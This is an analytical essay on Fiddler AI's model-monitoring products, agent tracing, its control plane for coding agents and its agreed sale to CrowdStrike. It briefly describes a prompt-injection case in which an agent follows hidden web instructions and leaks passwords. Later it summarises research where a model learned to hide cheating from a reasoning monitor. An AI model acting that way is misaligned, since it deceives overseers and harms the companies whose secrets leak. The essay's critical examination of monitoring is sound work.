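This hypothetical check has an F1 of 0.94 on balanced data, the same as Fiddler's jailbreak model. Other combinations of hit rate and false-alarm rate would give the same score, and Fiddler's report does not list the two rates separately, so a buyer cannot work out how many alerts to expect.

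If the customer only logs the alerts, its staff must read 10,890 prompts to find 900 harmful ones. If it blocks the flagged prompts, 9,990 harmless requests fail and 100 harmful ones still get through. Cutting false alarms to 0.1 percent would make almost half the alerts correct, but the stricter threshold would probably miss more harmful prompts. Fiddler's documentation recommends more sensitive thresholds for blocking than for monitoring, so false alarms are likely to be most common where they inconvenience users most. Fiddler lists false positives among the difficulties of guardrails and advises customers to test their thresholds.

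### What a trust score leaves out

"Trust" in these products means a set of measured scores, each narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. For example, a high faithfulness score means the supplied documents support the answer, but the answer can still be wrong if those documents are out of date.

The scores also come without the explanations that Fiddler originally sold. In an example from the documentation, an LLM describes the Yorkshire Terrier and the Cavalier King Charles Spaniel as small companion dogs. The source text calls both breeds small but does not call them companions. The answer scores 0.194, below the threshold of 0.5. The word "companion" may have lowered the score, but the sample output contains only the number. A Shapley attribution for a loan would at least have listed how much income and debt contributed. Elsewhere, Fiddler promises "detailed explanations" of policy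 violations, but its sample safety result lists only categories and scores. Even a perfect account of what was wrong with the answer would not explain why the LLM wrote it. Fiddler's analysis tools can help an engineer look for the cause by grouping bad answers and showing what their prompts have in common.

### Who was buying

In December 2024, Fiddler AI announced a "Series B Prime" of $18.6 million, an extension of its 2021 round. New investors included the venture arms of Cisco, Samsung and the consulting firm Capgemini. Capgemini planned to include Fiddler in the package it used to build generative AI for clients, which would make Capgemini a sales channel as well as an investor. Fiddler told The American Bazaar that the risks of hallucination, unsafe answers and privacy breaches were keeping LLMs in testing, and that its scores and guardrails would help companies release them. It gave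 no figures for how many projects these risks had stalled or how many its software had helped release.

The US Navy was also a customer. In autumn 2022, it and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, signed agreements with five companies, including Fiddler and Arize, according to ExecutiveBiz's *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*. The companies were to speed up the retraining of models that help underwater drones recognise mines and other threats. At an exercise a year later, the time for an update fell from six months to a few days, a cut of 97 percent, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Fiddler uses the figure in its marketing, but it comes from a joint project and does not show how much Fiddler contributed.

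In April 2025 the project received another $16.5 million, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). Domino Data Lab was the main contractor and Fiddler a partner. But the Navy had started with Fiddler's older product. The Defense Innovation Unit's catalogue entry, *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*, lists "Model Performance Management" with drift detection and explanations for images, and does not mention scoring of language models.

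## A control plane for agents and the agreed sale to CrowdStrike, 2026

An agent works in a loop. It prompts an LLM for the next step, uses a tool such as a document search or a claims system, reads the result and prompts the LLM again until the task is done. The chipmaker AMD said one request to a company's agent can involve hundreds of operations, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026).

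A small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of failure over many steps. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, and one wrong step spoils the result, it succeeds only 61 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Real agents can do better because they sometimes notice and fix their mistakes.

Fiddler records such a run at three levels. A session covers a whole conversation or job, a trace covers one request, and a span covers one step, such as a model call or a search. A span can contain other spans, for example when one agent hands part of the task to another, so a trace forms a tree. The method comes from distributed tracing, which engineers already used to follow a request through many connected programs.

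Suppose an insurer's customer has a burst pipe and asks an AI agent to claim $8,000 for the repair. Her 2026 policy pays at most $5,000 for burst pipes, but the 2024 edition paid up to $10,000.

| Span | What happened | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | Decides to look up the policy | 0.9 s | None |
| 2. Document search | Returns the 2024 edition | 0.2 s | None |
| 3. Model call | Concludes that the policy covers $8,000 | 1.4 s | None |
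| 4. Claims system | Approves $8,000 | 0.3 s | None |

Software that watches only the infrastructure would show four successful steps in 2.8 seconds. A faithfulness check would also pass, because the answer agrees with the document the search returned. An engineer who opens the trace can find the 2024 edition at span 2 and restrict the search to current policies. But somebody has to suspect a mistake first, and by then the insurer has approved $3,000 too much.

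### From watching agents to restraining them

Fiddler's founders based their 2026 pitch on this limit of monitoring. "Visibility is not the same thing as control," Fiddler wrote on 27 January, when it announced a $30 million Series C led by RPS Ventures. By its own count, the round brought its total funding to $100 million. The money was for a control plane, a term from networking and cloud computing for the layer that controls what the machines below it may do. Fiddler's version would let a company observe, govern and restrain all its agents and models from one layer.

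The founders listed four kinds of control. A company should be able to reconstruct the chain of decisions behind an outcome, enforce its policies while the agent is running, keep its evaluations calibrated, and cap what agents spend, since one request can set off many retries and further model calls. For the insurer, enforcement would mean a rule at span 4 that blocks approval unless the edition matches the customer's contract. The insurer would have to think of that rule before the control plane could apply it to every claim.

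Checking an agent at every step also slows it down and can stop harmless work. Fiddler's Centor Models add less than 80 milliseconds to each request they review, the company told Deutscher (2026) in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. That delay is negligible for a single answer, but 300 checks in a row could add up to 24 seconds. False alarms accumulate as errors do. If each check wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless steps, about 40 percent of 50-step tasks will have at least one false alarm.

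In January the control plane was still mostly at the planning stage. Fiddler (2026) wrote in its press release that the product "will deliver" these functions, but in the same release Timothy Murphy of RPS Ventures called Fiddler the first company to deliver a true control plane. Karthik Rao, chief executive of the audience-measurement company Nielsen, praised the existing product and looked forward to the control plane's "upcoming rollout". Fiddler's later product page, *The Control Plane for Enterprise AI Agents*, includes Rao's praise but not his mention of the upcoming rollout.

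According to CIO Influence's *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Power the Control Plane for AI*, Fiddler also announced that its revenue had grown "more than 4x" in 18 months. BriefGlance's *Fiddler AI Raises $30M to Build the Control Plane for Enterprise AI* (2026) reported this as growth of more than 400 percent, but revenue that quadruples has grown by 300 percent. Both figures come from the company's own claim, and neither gives much indication of Fiddler's size without the starting revenue.

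### Coding agents

In April 2026 Fiddler bought Lumeus, whose product enforced policies on coding agents in the programmer's editor, at the command line, and in the connections through which agents reach other tools. Fiddler said Lumeus could not follow an agent beyond the development environment, while Fiddler's own product monitored agents in production. The founders added that a control plane has to cover both "or it isn't a control plane at all". By their own account, their January product did not meet that standard.

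A coding agent poses risks that a chatbot does not, because it often has a programmer's access to files and systems. Fiddler cited the software developer Simon Willison, who warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent with all three might follow hidden instructions on a web page and send a company's passwords to a stranger.

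On 23 June Fiddler introduced a control plane for coding agents. It attaches to a company's gateway, the software that already routes the company's requests to LLMs. It combines the agent's records of its session, its plan and the files it touched with the gateway's records of requests, answers, costs and delays. A company can use the combined records to work out what it spent on LLMs for each finished code change. When a request arrives, the software lets it through, blocks it, or masks the sensitive part and lets the rest continue.

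The product had two detectors, one for personal and health data and one for secrets such as passwords and access keys. Fiddler based its case for the second on figures from GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection. GitGuardian counted 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34 percent more than a year earlier, and found that code changes written with agents leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. Leaks are a real danger and a sensible place to begin, but detecting them is a much narrower task than governing agents in general. Neither detector would catch an agent that used an outdated policy document.

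### The adoption argument

Fiddler has claimed since its founding that distrust holds back the use of AI. In their 2026 Series C post, the founders went further, calling the work of making AI systems governable and trustworthy "the prerequisite for adoption". They wrote that a company without a control plane faces a "Trust Tax" of manual reviews, human approvals and improvised tests before every release. Eventually, they argued, the company doubts that AI is worth the money, and its projects never get beyond demonstrations.

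The argument combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: a lack of trust holds back deployment, monitoring and control raise trust, and the deployment that results is responsible.

The founders' main evidence that a lack of trust holds back deployment is a figure from an MIT report that 95 percent of generative AI pilots fail. They took it from a Forbes article titled *MIT Finds 95% Of GenAI Pilots Fail Because Companies Avoid Friction*. Avoiding friction is a different explanation from lacking trust. If anything, it suggests that companies have too few checks, since reviews and approvals are friction. The failure rate could also be high because the tools are not useful enough or the projects cost too much.

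Fiddler's own posts about coding agents contain better evidence, and most of it counts against the claim. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84 percent of developers were using AI tools or planning to, and over half used them daily. In a 2025 report from Snyk, which sells security software, 80 percent of developers admitted to bypassing security policies when they used such tools. At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code by April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Fiddler itself wrote, "The adoption curve is steep. The governance gap is steeper." If adoption can get this far ahead of governance, governance was not a prerequisite for it.

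The claim is more plausible for an agent that approves insurance payments or advises patients. A patient cannot check medical advice the way a programmer can usually read and test code before anyone depends on it. Hospitals and banks also answer to regulators. Fiddler's growth is consistent with such companies wanting controls before they release agents, but it would look the same if they had bought the software for agents they were going to release anyway.

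Evidence from customers that monitoring and control raise trust is thin. Rao's endorsement contains no numbers. The Navy's faster model updates do not show whether sailors relied on the models more. When AMD announced its collaboration with Fiddler on 16 November, it named no customer using the combination and gave no performance results, EconoTimes reported. A useful test would follow similar projects with and without such controls and count how many reached production and how many later had to be withdrawn.

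Trust should also depend on how well the controls work. On its product page, Fiddler advertises "99% precision" in blocking jailbreaks in production, which means that 99 of every 100 prompts it blocks are jailbreaks. That would largely resolve the worry about false alarms. If a million prompts included 1,000 jailbreaks and the check caught 900 of them, it could wrongly block only about 9 harmless prompts. But precision doesn't count the jailbreaks that get through, so a check that blocked only one obvious attack and missed a thousand others would have a precision of 100 percent.

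Good monitoring may also lower trust by uncovering faults that nobody knew about. Finding those faults is a reason to buy monitoring, but it will not necessarily speed up adoption.

**Deployment enabled in this way is responsible.** This is the weakest of the three claims, because a control plane enforces whatever policy its owner chooses. An insurer could use one to make its agent reject as many valid claims as the law allows, and to record each rejection. Fiddler points to the American NIST framework for AI risk, the ISO 42001 standard and the EU's AI Act, all of which favour continuous oversight over one-off audits. Traces can supply the records needed to comply with such rules, but somebody still has to decide whether an agent should be making the decision at all.

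The founders count human approvals as part of the Trust Tax, but these approvals are sometimes what makes a deployment responsible. Fiddler allows for this, since its policy controls can send high-risk actions through additional checks. It is still difficult to decide which approvals are waste, and a company under pressure to release its agents has an incentive to classify many of them that way.

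More agents can also cause more total harm even if each one is safer. Suppose a company has 100 agents that each cause ten incidents a year. It buys a control plane that halves the rate, and its new confidence leads it to triple the number of agents. Incidents rise from 1,000 to 1,500. The extra agents may do enough good to justify this, but the adoption argument doesn't distinguish between making agents safer and deploying more of them, even though the second can offset the first.

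### Can a trace show why an agent acted?

Fiddler began by explaining why a model gave a loan applicant a particular score, and it later promised to explain agents' actions too. Gade said in the Series C release that Fiddler understood "not just what agents do, but why they do it". In June Fiddler wrote that the agent's own records capture the "why", listing the session, the plan, the files touched and the context of the code change. CrowdStrike (2026) promised to let customers see what every agent did, "understand why it acted", and prove that it stayed within its task.

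From the trace, the insurer's engineer can infer that the agent approved $8,000 because the search returned the 2024 edition, and that is probably enough of an explanation for the engineer. But the trace doesn't show what inside the LLM led it to choose one action over another. Software calculates a Shapley value through an experiment, changing the inputs and observing the prediction, whereas a trace by itself only records the order of events, so the reader has to infer the causes.

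The plan and the written reasoning may not fill this gap, because the reasons the model puts into words can leave out what it did. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating, so anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest.

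The researchers applied that penalty on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often ordinary agents hide things. It is still a problem for anyone who treats a model's reasoning as a full account. It matters for Fiddler in particular because the company says its verdicts on coding agents are smarter because it scores the agent's plan as well as the single request. Scoring the plan helps when the agent describes it honestly, but if the agent leaves out the dangerous step, the score is based on an incomplete plan.

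However, the records of actions do not depend on the agent's honesty. If a coding agent deletes a test and describes the change as tidying up, the file history still shows the deletion. The gateway also records the requests that pass through it, whatever the agent writes about them. Baker and colleagues could tell that the cheating continued only because they did not rely on the model's own account. For an audit or for repairing a fault, a reliable record of what the agent did is often more useful than its explanation of why.

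Engineers can also use a trace to run an experiment. The insurer could rerun span 3 with the 2026 edition instead of the 2024 one, repeating the test several times because an LLM's answers vary. If the approved sum drops to $5,000 each time, the document caused the error. This approach resembles Fiddler's original method and explains the error much more reliably than the agent's own account.

CrowdStrike's promise to prove that an agent stayed within its task is harder to keep. The records cover only the routes that the company has connected, so they miss an agent that reaches a system another way. The insurer's agent also stayed within its task, doing what the customer asked, but approved the wrong amount.

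### The agreement with CrowdStrike

On 3 November 2026, at its conference in Barcelona, CrowdStrike announced agreements to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices, but The Wall Street Journal put them at about $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. Otto reported that CrowdStrike would pay mostly in cash, with some stock delivered in stages. Fiddler's software is to become Falcon Observe, part of CrowdStrike's Falcon security platform.

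George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called it "a flight recorder for every AI agent", with every decision "recorded and explained", according to Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*. The comparison is better than the promise that every decision will be explained, because investigators still have to work out the cause of a crash from the recorder's data, which can take months.

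Kurtz made his own version of the adoption argument in a post on X introducing a separate feature, the AI Kill Switch. According to Otto, he argued that companies will use more agents if they are confident they can stop them. Fiddler's founders had stressed knowing and governing what agents do, whereas Kurtz stresses being able to stop them. A switch that works from outside the model is valuable because nothing the agent writes can override it. But somebody has to know when to use it, and in the insurer's case nobody would have had a reason to, so Kurtz's argument depends on Fiddler's monitoring as well as the switch.

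CrowdStrike expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter of its fiscal year, which ends on 31 January 2027, subject to the usual conditions. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the acquisition as proposed.

### Why sell, and what happens to neutrality

In January the founders had praised their investors for believing that lasting infrastructure "is built patiently, over years, not quarters". They agreed to sell just over nine months later. Gade publicly attributed the sale to the convergence of AI security and observability, which he said means companies need to understand their agents, intervene and explain why. The state of the market suggests other reasons too.

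Larger companies were adding similar features to products that customers already had. New Relic, which sells monitoring for all kinds of software, launched a free tool for observing AI coding on 23 June, the same day Fiddler launched its product for coding agents, according to BriefGlance's *New Relic Aims to Tame AI Coding Chaos with Open-Source Observability* (2026). Customers may still pay for the data they send, but the tool gave existing New Relic customers an easy alternative to a new supplier.

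Security companies were entering the AI market through acquisitions. In September 2025 CrowdStrike agreed to acquire Pangea, which makes guardrails for generative AI, for around $260 million, as Millares (2025) reported in *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025*. CrowdStrike was therefore a far bigger competitor to Fiddler in guardrails before agreeing to buy it. On 23 November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy the network-security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in stock, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *'Zscaler was the biggest network asset still for sale'*, wrote that the deal might fill the last gap in CrowdStrike's platform and that customers may have concerns.

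CrowdStrike could also sell to companies that Fiddler would have had to win as customers one at a time. Kurtz told investors that Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's product for securing agents, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within its first year, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Fiddler had raised about $100 million in total.

The sale raises the question of whether Fiddler will remain "neutral", a word it has used in more than one sense. Fiddler works with LLMs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and many others, and CrowdStrike has a commercial reason to keep it that way, because CrowdStrike's customers use all of them. The AMD collaboration, announced two weeks after the sale, also suggests that Fiddler will keep working with competing vendors, since it already had several integrations with AMD's rival Nvidia.

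Neutrality between security suppliers is less certain. A company that buys its security from Palo Alto Networks, one of CrowdStrike's main competitors, may hesitate to send CrowdStrike a record of everything its agents do, a concern it would not have with an independent Fiddler. It may also find that Falcon Observe works best with the rest of Falcon. Fiddler's coding product can export its records in OpenTelemetry, a shared format that other monitoring tools can read. A practical test of the product's neutrality will be whether CrowdStrike keeps that export complete and affordable.

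CrowdStrike also builds its own AI models and introduced a family of them, SafeMind, in September 2026. Fiddler had objected to Google that a company should not explain the models it builds. That objection will also apply to CrowdStrike, Fiddler's new owner, if customers use Falcon Observe to check agents that run on SafeMind.
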